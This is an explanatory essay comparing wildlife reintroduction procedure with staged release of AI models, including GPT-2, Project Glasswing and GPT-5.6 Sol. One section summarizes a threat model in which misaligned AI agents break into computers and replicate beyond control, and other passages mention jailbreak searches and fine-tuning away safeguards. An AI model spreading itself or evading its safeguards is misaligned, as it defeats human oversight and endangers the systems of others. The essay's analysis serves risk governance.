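# Staged release of capable AI systems modeled on wildlife reintroduction practice

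## What is a wildlife reintroduction, and what would it mean to release AI that way?

A wildlife reintroduction is the release of a plant or animal species into a place where it once lived but has disappeared, with the aim of establishing a population that sustains itself. Biologists returned the first herd of Arabian oryx to Oman in 1982. They have also returned wolves to Yellowstone National Park and beavers to many European countries. They follow a written procedure based on several decades of successes and failures.

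AI companies face a similar problem. They build a system in confinement, can only partly test it there, and then have to decide how to release it. Many now choose a staged release, making the system available in steps by model size, user group or permitted use, and trying to learn from each step. The conservation procedure might give those steps a usable structure, or the two problems might be too different for it to help.

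### Kinds of translocation

The standard vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013), published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and civil-society organizations. The guidelines define a translocation as people moving living organisms from one area and releasing them in another, even by accident, as with a stowaway on a ship. A conservation translocation is deliberate and aims primarily to benefit a population, a species or an ecosystem. Benefiting only the released individuals is not enough, so nursing an injured owl and letting it go does not count.

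Conservationists also classify releases by location. A species' indigenous range is the area where historical records or physical evidence show or suggest that it has lived. Releasing animals within that range is reinforcement if others of their species still live there, and reintroduction if the species has disappeared from the area. Releasing them outside the range for a conservation purpose is a conservation introduction, which may be intended to save a species whose home is becoming uninhabitable (assisted colonisation) or to have a related species fill the ecological role of an extinct one (ecological replacement). Gaywood and Stanley-Price, in *Moving Species*, the opening chapter of a recent handbook, use the same categories and describe them as widely accepted.

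The IUCN treats conservation introductions as especially risky. Many species have become invasive after people moved them outside their ranges, and the damage can take decades to show.

IUCN also defines "release" narrowly. It excludes placing organisms in conditions that differ significantly from their natural habitat, for example at an unnatural density or with people supplying their food. Moving an animal from a zoo to a breeding center is therefore not a release.

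### The procedure, step by step

Planners start with a goal, usually the number and size of the populations they want and a time frame. They then set objectives, which must address every known or presumed threat to the species, and choose actions to meet those objectives. Each action needs a schedule, resources and someone accountable for it.

Before deciding on a translocation, planners compare it with alternatives such as restoring habitat, controlling predators or disease where the species still lives, changing the law, or offering people financial incentives. They might also do nothing, which IUCN counts as a real option because a declining species sometimes adapts without help. IUCN also lists motives that do not qualify as conservation, including purely academic experiment, getting rid of surplus captive stock, and attracting funding or publicity.

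At this point, planners assess feasibility and risk, and can end the project based on what they find. Feasibility depends on whether suitable habitat exists, whether the climate there will stay suitable, and whether a source population can spare enough healthy founders, the individuals that will start the new population. The project also needs licenses, secure funding and some accommodation with nearby communities. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and planners should assess larger risks more thoroughly. They should assess risk even when evidence is thin, because a lack of data "does not indicate absence of risk".

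IUCN's guidelines are slightly inconsistent about what to do when doubt remains. The summary rules out any translocation where the risk is high or remains uncertain, but the body applies that rule only to releases outside the species' indigenous range. The narrower rule is more plausible, since every release involves some uncertainty. When desk research cannot settle a specific question, such as what wiped the species out, planners may run a small trial release to answer it. IUCN allows this only if they can mitigate or reverse any unacceptable effects.

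Planners decide how many founder animals to release, of what age and sex, in which season and at which sites. Releasing more animals improves the odds of success but further depletes the source population. Spreading releases over several years and sites protects the project from a single bad season or location. Planners also choose between a hard release, in which the animals go straight into the wild, and a soft release, in which they first have a period of acclimatization, training or feeding, usually in an enclosure at the site. IUCN does not assume that soft release is better, and notes that it can increase stress in wild-caught animals.

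Planners also design the monitoring before the release. They decide what evidence would show progress or failure, who will collect it and who will pass it on. They survey the site too, because without a baseline they couldn't tell which later changes the release caused. Afterward they track survival, breeding and spread and, where relevant, behavior, disease, genetics, effects on other species and the attitudes of local people.

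Managers use the results to adjust the project, which IUCN calls adaptive management. In advance, they write down competing models of how the population will behave, then check which ones fit the data. This is stricter than just changing course when things look bad. They may suspend a measure that is working, such as supplementary feeding, to find out whether the population needs it. If the project keeps failing, or the released species does unacceptable harm, managers turn to the exit strategy, a plan they wrote before release that sets out what would end the project and how.

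Publication is nominally the last step, but IUCN wants teams to start reporting when they first intend a release. It asks for thorough reports of failures as well as successes, preferably in peer-reviewed journals, because other teams will use them to plan their own releases.

### Three phases of a released population

A reintroduced population that survives tends to go through three phases, establishment, growth and regulation, and IUCN wants monitoring to follow them. Establishment lasts from the first release until the effects of the move have worn off. During that time, stress, chance deaths in a small group or a delay before breeding can hold numbers down. In the growth phase, the population increases, often quickly, and may expand its range, until it approaches the number the habitat can support. Regulation begins when crowding reduces survival or the number of young that join the population.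 The lengths of establishment and growth vary widely between species.

Undoing a release means removing the whole population, which may be possible only very early on, when its undesirable effects may not yet be visible.

### Where the guidelines came from

IUCN first stated its position on moving living organisms in 1987 and set up a Reintroduction Specialist Group the following year. Researchers were publishing little on reintroduction at the time. Gaywood and Stanley-Price cite a count of fewer than ten papers a year before the early 1990s, and 454 in the fifteen years to 2005.

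IUCN's council approved a first set of guidelines in 1995, and the organization published them in 1998. The specialist group gave its motive in IUCN's *Reintroduction guidelines*, writing of single-species restorations that "Some succeed, many fail". It wanted future releases to be justifiable and likely to work, and conservationists to learn from each attempt whether or not it succeeded.

By 2010 the 1998 text looked too narrow. It was modeled on returning a single species to its former habitat, but climate change was making some former habitats unsuitable. A task force under Mark Stanley Price, a biologist who had worked on the Oman oryx project, wrote the revision between 2010 and 2012. IUCN's invasive-species specialists took part because a species moved for its own protection can still become a pest. A steering committee adopted the revision on 5 September 2012, according to IUCN (2012),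 and IUCN published it in 2013. IUCN's announcement, *Saving Species By Translocation* (2013), traced the document to thirty years of experience, including early work with the oryx, the golden lion tamarin in Brazil and the red wolf in the United States.

That edition, Version 1.0, is still current, and the IUCN specialist group's page, *Conservation Translocation Guidelines*, presents it as the discipline's reference standard. IUCN has since added companion documents, on confiscated live organisms in 2019 and on conflict between people and wildlife in 2023. The 2025 addition, *IUCN guidelines on responsible translocation of displaced organisms* (Sherman, Menon and colleagues), covers animals, plants and fungi that trade, habitat destruction, disasters or capture have removed from their habitats. People release many thousands of confiscated individuals every year, often without disease screening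 and in many cases in places where the species is not native. Release looks like an easy way to deal with them, and it attracts donors. Under the 2025 guidelines, a release should not proceed if it poses more than a low risk to wild members of the species, other wildlife, ecosystems or humans, or a high risk to the welfare of the released individuals.

In the 2013 document, IUCN warns that "specific elements should not be selected in isolation to justify a translocation". IUCN was writing about wildlife, but the reason for the warning seems to apply to AI as well, since the steps depend on one another. For example, monitoring cannot trigger an exit if nobody has written down what failure would look like. An AI developer who copied the sheltered first release but skipped the comparison with alternatives would have kept the part of the procedure that looks best and left out a part that might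 have stopped the project.

### What an AI developer releases

The AI models in question are computer programs whose behavior comes mostly from training rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well at tasks such as predicting text. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows.

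A developer can keep the file and offer a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer controls or contracts for and takes users' requests over the internet. The developer can monitor what users do, refuse some requests, close accounts or shut down the service. Governments can also intervene in a hosted service. *The Next Ecology*, a forum essay, describes how the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, from 12 to 30 June 2026.

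The developer can instead publish the file. Anyone can then download, copy and run the open-weight model, and people with the skill can alter it. The developer sees little of what happens next and cannot recall the copies.

### Existing comparisons between AI and ecology

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison between wildlife reintroduction and staged AI release. Several writers have applied other ecological ideas to AI, mostly ideas about invasion and runaway growth.

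The closest work is by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They consider AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and ask when a population of misaligned agents could break into computers, start more agents there and keep growing. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

A population has N agents, and a joint attempt to add more takes time τ on average. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new agents per existing agent. During time τ, a fraction μ of the agents disappears through shutdown, detection or lack of funds. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

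A hypothetical example shows why population size matters. Suppose a tenth of the agents disappear in each period, and a successful joint attempt adds two agents for each member of the group. The population grows if joint attempts succeed more than 5% of the time. If ten agents working together succeed 2% of the time and a hundred succeed 8% of the time, the ten die out and the hundred spread, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call such a threshold in population size a strong Allee effect. If the agents do not collaborate, their chance of success does not depend on how many there are, so there is no threshold.

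Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a small group of agents cannot show that a large one is safe. They propose "population pacing", in which developers would deploy gradually larger populations in controlled environments, measure how hacking ability grows with numbers, and re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models. This is staged release with a specified measurement at every step. They call their model a toy and don't intend it for precise prediction. Among other simplifications, it holds the loss rate constant, although a larger population might be easier to detect. Their aim is also the opposite of a reintroduction's, since conservationists release enough founders to get a population above the critical size, while Crawley and Tanaka want to keep one below it.

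Lawyers have compared AI to invasive species. In *Python Hunting* (2025), Stone and Stone liken abandoned robots and other AI-driven objects to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. They suggest licenses for producing and possessing high-risk AI, criminal penalties for uncontrolled release, and bounties. They also cite two earlier essays that use the phrase "invasive species" for AI, by Sean McDonald (2024) and P A Martin Börjesson (2025). *The Ecology of AI Risk*, by Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, for use in governance. A contributor to GeekWire argues that AI now changes whole environments and that people mislead themselves by discussing it as a software release. All of this work concerns harm from things that spread. The literature on AI has not covered the planned,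 licensed and monitored release of something that people want to see established.

### Proposed counterparts

The pairings below are therefore conjectures, with no published source behind them, and some may well fail.

| In a reintroduction | Possible counterpart in AI | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The first copies of a model that a developer makes available | Copies of one model are identical, so releasing more of them adds no variety |
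| Release site | The first group of users, or the first permitted use | Users can carry a model's output anywhere at once |
| Enclosure | Restricted access to a hosted model | The model may never leave it |
| Monitoring | Usage logs, incident reports and tests after release | The developer has no logs from open-weight copies that others run |
| Removal | Withdrawing access | This works for a hosted model and fails for weights that people have already downloaded |

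The enclosure is the hardest of these to map onto AI. IUCN does not count organisms as released while they remain dependent on provisioning, and a hosted model depends on its developer's computers to run. Under a strict reading, a hosted model would still be in captivity even if millions of people used it, and only publishing the weights would be a release. That is probably too strict, because a hosted model, unlike an oryx in a pen, can do a great deal of good or harm while still enclosed. Still, the strict reading separates two decisions that the term "staged release" combines: widening access to a model that the developer can still switch off, and giving up the ability to switch it off.

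The word "reintroduction" is a doubtful fit for AI. A new model has no indigenous range to return to, so its release looks more like a conservation introduction. IUCN requires an especially high level of confidence about how the organism will perform over the long term in such introductions. Developers also release models largely to earn money, and IUCN does not count commercial releases as conservation translocations.

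## How are AI systems released in stages today?

AI developers have used the term "staged release" since at least 2019, when OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-2. OpenAI released small versions of the model to the public first and larger ones later. In the main cases of 2026, developers gave their strongest model to a few chosen organizations first, while everyone else waited or got it with some abilities blocked.

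### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because the company feared that people would use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

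OpenAI added a plan for further steps later, moving in May to what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review. By then some researchers had praised the withholding as a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) It published the weights each time, so it could not undo any of these releases.

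Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained what OpenAI wanted from the gaps. Its staff would analyze the risks of each size and use what they learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. Other researchers would have time to work on defenses, and the public would have time to become more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger models:

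- Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text.
- The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it.
- The University of Oregon studied its biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output.

OpenAI staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. They acknowledged that they probably wouldn't see the work of a skilled group such as a government agency.

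In August OpenAI said that a finding from one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change its plan to release the full model. This is the closest any of the cases here comes to a published stopping condition, but OpenAI gave no figures, so it could treat the results as grounds for either caution or release. The August post cited Cornell research in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said that such results made the company more cautious. By November Cornell had scored the three larger versions for credibility, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Middlebury researchers had meanwhile fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a narrow set of texts, to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI released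 the full model despite this finding, and even though its detector caught only about 95% of the model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model in November may not have mattered much. In August, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling had trained their own version and published the weights. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it completed the staged release partly to give the field one full example.

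GPT-2's release would have met the IUCN's requirement that a trial release have a stated question, because OpenAI had real questions, paid attention to the answers and published them. It would have failed the reversibility requirement at every step.

### From smaller models to fewer users

Three years later, Stability AI tried a different order with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first and planning to publish the weights afterward. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper describes staged release as a gradual release over a predetermined time, with gaps for monitoring misuse and studying harms. Substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, according to the paper.

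Most of the strongest models are now hosted, and "staged release" has become a looser term. It usually means starting with limited access and using that period to find and fix problems. Releasing a small version of a model first shows a developer how the public will behave, but not what the large version can do. A limited release tests the large version itself, but with hand-picked users who may behave nothing like the public.

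Developers can stage at least six things, and most releases combine several of them:

- **Model size.** This was the main variable for GPT-2.
- **Number and type of users.** A developer might begin with its own staff, then add outside testers, selected companies and finally anyone with an account.
- **Permitted uses.** A contract can limit early users to one kind of work, such as finding flaws in their own software.
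- **Tools and fine-tuning.** A model that can run programs and work unattended for hours can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Customers who can fine-tune a model may be able to train its safeguards away.
- **Strength of safeguards.** The developer can block whole subjects at first and then narrow the block, or lift it for users it has checked.
- **Weights.** The developer can run a hosted version before it publishes the file.

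Publishing a model's weights is the only release stage that ends the developer's control altogether. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, therefore recommend giving partial access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its safeguards or plans. Once the weights are public, users can disable external filters and fine-tune the model to undo its safety training.

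When a developer gives some users access before others, somebody has to choose who goes first, and that choice affects the feedback the developer gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that outside auditors might expect to lose their early access if they reported something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose the early users instead. In 2026 developers have mostly chosen the early users themselves, lately with the US government involved.

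### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview within the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes a 24-hour review before staff could use an early version widely. Anthropic had never held such a review before, and wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It opened internal use on 24 February 2026.

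Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers, often without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report within 90 days on what it learned.

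Anthropic said Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair important software before other developers produced models with similar abilities. It was therefore mainly a head start for defenders, and only secondarily a test of whether the model was fit for wider release. Before releasing other models of this class, Anthropic said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a less dangerous model in its Opus series. It did not say how well the safeguards would have to perform. Its safety framework, the published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, had not required it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card.

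Anthropic published an initial update on 22 May, well within the 90 days. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with the model. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

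Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. A staged release should reveal this kind of problem, because a test inside the company could have measured how fast the model found flaws but not how fast maintainers could fix them.

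In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a decent reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the industry's convention is to wait about 90 days. At launch it also published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the withheld details, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered them. Its evidence that Mythos is better than other models is weaker. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but that compares Mythos with an older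 Anthropic model, not a competitor's.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the project by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organizations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and required each one to meet its security standards before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the expansion brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Anthropic again said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release. It did not say in any of the three announcements what result would make it pause the expansion or withdraw a partner's access.

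### One model under different safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public and announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It may have finished work on the safeguards that week, or the 2 June post may already have been out of date when published. Outsiders can't tell which, because the earlier posts didn't name a test the safeguards had to pass.

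Anthropic published evidence about its safeguards with the release. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them before they do so at scale.

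Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

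Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, goes further than the launch post and describes Mythos 5 as lacking these classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A security team and a virology laboratory could then use the same model with different capabilities restricted.

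This arrangement gives Anthropic finer control than OpenAI had with GPT-2. Anthropic can give one group access to one subject, and later withdraw it, without changing anything for other users.

It also changes what Anthropic can learn. The company now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days and uses the records to look for attacks spread over many requests and for harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake. It deliberately made the classifiers too strict at first, intending to relax them later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later change to the biology safeguards that substantially reduced mistaken blocking. This resembles conservationists' adaptive management, but Anthropic's launch post gave no error rate at which the company would relax a safeguard, and no level of misuse at which it would tighten one or halt the expansion of Mythos 5.

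Some stages had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans until 22 June and planned to charge extra for it after that, because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. A company can also call this a staged rollout, and customers may not be able to tell it from one done for safety.

After the US government suspended both models in June, Anthropic kept the same division between a public model and a restricted one. In October it reorganized cybersecurity access into three tiers, which security teams apply for based on the work they do, and moved the Glasswing members into the tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model, with Mythos still open only to vetted organizations. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version, Fable, nearly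 matched Mythos, scoring 74.6% to its 75.3%.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

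The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A participating developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, not the public one. The order sets no timetable for moving from trusted partners to the public. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit. A&O Shearman, a law firm, noted that earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days, and saw the cut as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

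The order thus adds a stage in which the government is the first outside user. The government fairly clearly wants to learn how much the model would help someone attack computer systems. But the threshold is secret, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. There is no published result that would stop a release, and the government cannot impose one under this framework.

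Having developers and officials choose early users together is a partial step toward the staged release board proposed in 2021, but neither side is neutral. The partners' job is to protect infrastructure, and nobody has asked them to audit the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next flagship model under a similar arrangement before the 60 days were up. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of three models, of which Sol was the most capable. The company said the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

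Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the government had individually approved roughly 20 partners. The Stack cited Bloomberg for the same number. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* also described the partners as government-approved and added that they could use versions with relaxed safeguards. A government that can strike names from a list of partners has more control over a release than one that only receives the list. The reports of approval are probably right, but OpenAI's own announcement does not confirm them.

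OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, and did not want government vetting of early users to become the normal way of releasing models. It argued that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, people defending computer systems, and partners abroad. It agreed because it thought a short preview was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

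OpenAI said the preview was meant to test whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialized AI chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks, and human testers were to keep looking during the preview. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. That put it below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

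OpenAI published no result that would have delayed the next step, and had already promised general availability "in the coming weeks". The model became generally available on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026), 13 days after the preview began. Twenty organizations could probably show in that time whether the safeguards interfered with normal work. They were much less likely to reveal how criminals would use the model, because OpenAI and the government had picked them for being trustworthy. Human testers could partly make up for this by deliberately attacking the safeguards, but they could do that without a preview.

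### Does staging add anything?

There is a reasonable case that staging is mostly unnecessary. Most new models are only a little better than models the public already has. If the step is small, the wide release of the previous model has already served as the trial, and holding the new one back for a few weeks reveals little. GPT-2's last step looks small in hindsight, at least by the Cornell credibility scores. A careful developer can also test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leave a safety margin in case the tests miss something, make its safeguards hard to evade, and monitor how people use the model. If it does all of that well, a limited first release might catch very little that the other measures would miss. Staging also delays access for some people who would use the model to protect hospitals or water systems.

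Both parts of this argument depend on conditions that did not hold in early 2026. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger jump in capability than most earlier releases. Small jumps also matter more near a dangerous threshold, because a model that can find the pieces of an attack but can't put them together may need only a modest improvement to complete one. Sol seems to have been near that point. As for the other protections, Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. OpenAI acknowledged in June that no evaluation could cover every product setup, multi-step attack or real workflow. A limited first stage is more useful when the testing before release and the safeguards after it are weaker.

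For a hosted model, the most useful form of staged release may be to hold back particular features rather than the whole model. A developer could first release the model without fine-tuning access or the tools that let it work alone for long periods, or offer these only to as many users as its staff can monitor. Most people would still get most of the benefit straight away.

A release stage is defensible only if it can change what the developer does next or give somebody time to prepare. Project Glasswing gave defenders about two months before Fable 5 reached the public, and they found thousands of flaws, so it was probably worth doing even if Anthropic learned nothing about its safeguards. The Sol preview is harder to defend for either reason. It lasted thirteen days, about the average time it takes to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had announced the wider release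 before the first partner could report a problem.

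## How often do reintroductions fail, and how reliable is the record?

Published reviews put the success rate of conservation translocations between 26% and about 75%. Much of that spread comes from how the reviewers counted rather than what happened to the animals. Conservationists have been trying to count their failures since the 1980s, but no one has made a comparable effort for staged AI releases.

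### The published success rates

*Translocation as a species conservation tool* (Griffith, Scott and colleagues, 1989) was the first large count. It reported a survey of wildlife managers in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States about releases of native birds and mammals between 1973 and 1986. The managers carried out nearly 700 translocations a year. Of these, 90% involved game species, and those releases succeeded 86% of the time. The rate for threatened, endangered or sensitive species was 46%, the figure later reviewers usually quote.

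Wolf, Griffith and colleagues (1996), in *Avian and Mammalian Translocations*, followed up the same programs in 1993 and found a success rate of 67%. The comparable figure for 1987 is 66%, not 46%, because the 67% includes game species. Although the average barely changed, about 38% of the programs with usable answers reported a different outcome from six years earlier, and some populations that had been declining were now sustaining themselves. A program's result on one date is therefore weak evidence of its eventual outcome.

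Griffith and colleagues had linked success to several factors, including longer release programs and species that reproduce quickly. Those two links did not hold up in the follow-up analysis, but the links to habitat quality, the number of animals released and release into the core of the species' historical range did. A manager who relied on the 1989 findings might have favored fast-breeding species without good evidence.

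Other reviewers worked from published papers. Fischer and Lindenmayer (2000), in *An assessment of the published results of animal relocations*, read 180 case studies from 12 journals. Morris, Brook and colleagues (2021), in *Factors affecting success of conservation translocations of terrestrial vertebrates*, report that this review found a 26% success rate, which they suspect is too low. For 47% of the reintroductions, the outcome was still uncertain at the time of publication.

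Later papers cite different success rates from Bubac and colleagues' 2019 review. *What has biotelemetry ever done for avian translocations?* (Lee, Hodgson and Bearhop, 2022) gives 54% success, 20.9% failure and 25.1% unknown, and *Recruitment of Captive-Reared Florida Grasshopper Sparrows After Translocation* gives the same figures, rounded. *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) gives 56% success, with no breakdown. The 54% figure is probably right, because it and the failure and unknown rates add up to 100%.

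In *A global review of animal translocation programs*, Resende, Viana-Junior and colleagues (2020) found 145 articles from 1986 to 2017 and made a separate record for each species in each article. Of the 275 records, 128 (47%) were listed as successes and 25 as failures, while 108 had no reported outcome. The remaining 14 were pending or fell between success and failure.

All of these literature reviews divide the successes by the total number of cases, including those with no known result. Dividing by successes plus failures instead gives very different rates:

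| Review | Success, all cases | Outcome unknown, pending or partial | Success, clear outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Lindenmayer | 26% | 47% | about 49% |
| Bubac and colleagues | 54% | 25% | 72% |
| Resende and colleagues | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| Morris and colleagues | 45% | 40% | 75% |

(The Fischer and Lindenmayer row assumes that the 26% and the 47% describe the same reintroductions.)

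This choice moves Resende's rate by 37 percentage points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the first column. Neither method gives the true rate. Counting only clear outcomes assumes the unknown cases would split the same way as the known ones, which seems optimistic if teams stop monitoring or reporting when things go badly. Counting every case treats a population that is doing fine but only two years old as if it had not succeeded.

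### What counts as success

Most conservationists agree that a successful translocation ends in a viable, self-sustaining population, but it takes a long time to establish whether this has happened. Harding, Griffiths and Black (2025), in *Factors influencing species reintroduction success*, give the example of the red kite, a bird of prey that conservationists first returned to the United Kingdom in 1989. It bred early on at some sites and had problems at others. People started citing the project as a success only about thirty years later, when there were 1,800 breeding pairs.

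Most teams don't wait that long and use earlier milestones instead. Harding and colleagues read 341 case studies from IUCN's series *Global Re-introduction Perspectives*, in which practitioners describe and rate their own projects. The most common reason for calling a project successful was reproduction in the wild, which 95 teams gave. Another 57 cited survival.

Thomas and colleagues used an even earlier milestone for large carnivores, counting an animal as a success if it was alive in the wild six months after release, and 66% met that standard. The researchers describe this as above average for land vertebrates, but the comparison is doubtful because most of the other reviews assessed whole populations, not individual animals. Observers saw only 37% of the animals engage in reproductive behavior, which for solitary species included just spending time with the opposite sex. The researchers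 say this is likely an undercount and warn against treating six months' survival as proof that a population has established itself.

Reported failure rates can depend heavily on how outcomes are defined. Two research groups, unaware of each other, reviewed translocations of insects and other land arthropods at the same time, then compared their results in Nason, Lloyd and colleagues (2021), *Maximizing the effectiveness of qualitative systematic reviews*. They found similar success rates, between 52% and 58%, but different failure rates. One group asked project leaders to choose between success, partial success and failure, and found that 15% had failed. The other applied a fixed rule that required the population to still be present after more than one life cycle, and found that 31% had failed.

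The two groups also reported different numbers of animals released, with an average of 2,640 per translocation in the survey and 1,281 in the data taken mainly from the literature. The projects overlapped only partly, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in failure rates, but a reader of only one review would not have seen the problem.

### A common standard for 514 translocations

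Morris and colleagues made the most careful attempt to apply one standard to all translocations. They collected 514 translocations of 293 species of land vertebrates, carried out between 1895 and 2017, from English-language journal papers and the IUCN series. They left out releases that were for hunting, were mainly experiments, or helped only the individual animals.

The IUCN authors rated their own projects on a four-point scale, from failure to highly successful, with no criteria for choosing a rating. Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with what had happened to the animals. Of the projects rated as failures, 56% had high early mortality, and in 33% the population had died out. Of those rated as successes, 25% had produced a viable population, 27% a growing one and 29% some reproduction, while 10% reported only that many animals had survived.

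They then used this pattern to code the journal papers, which had no common scale, and classed 99 of those translocations as successes, 64 as failures and 123 as unclear. They dropped every project that an IUCN author had called partially successful.

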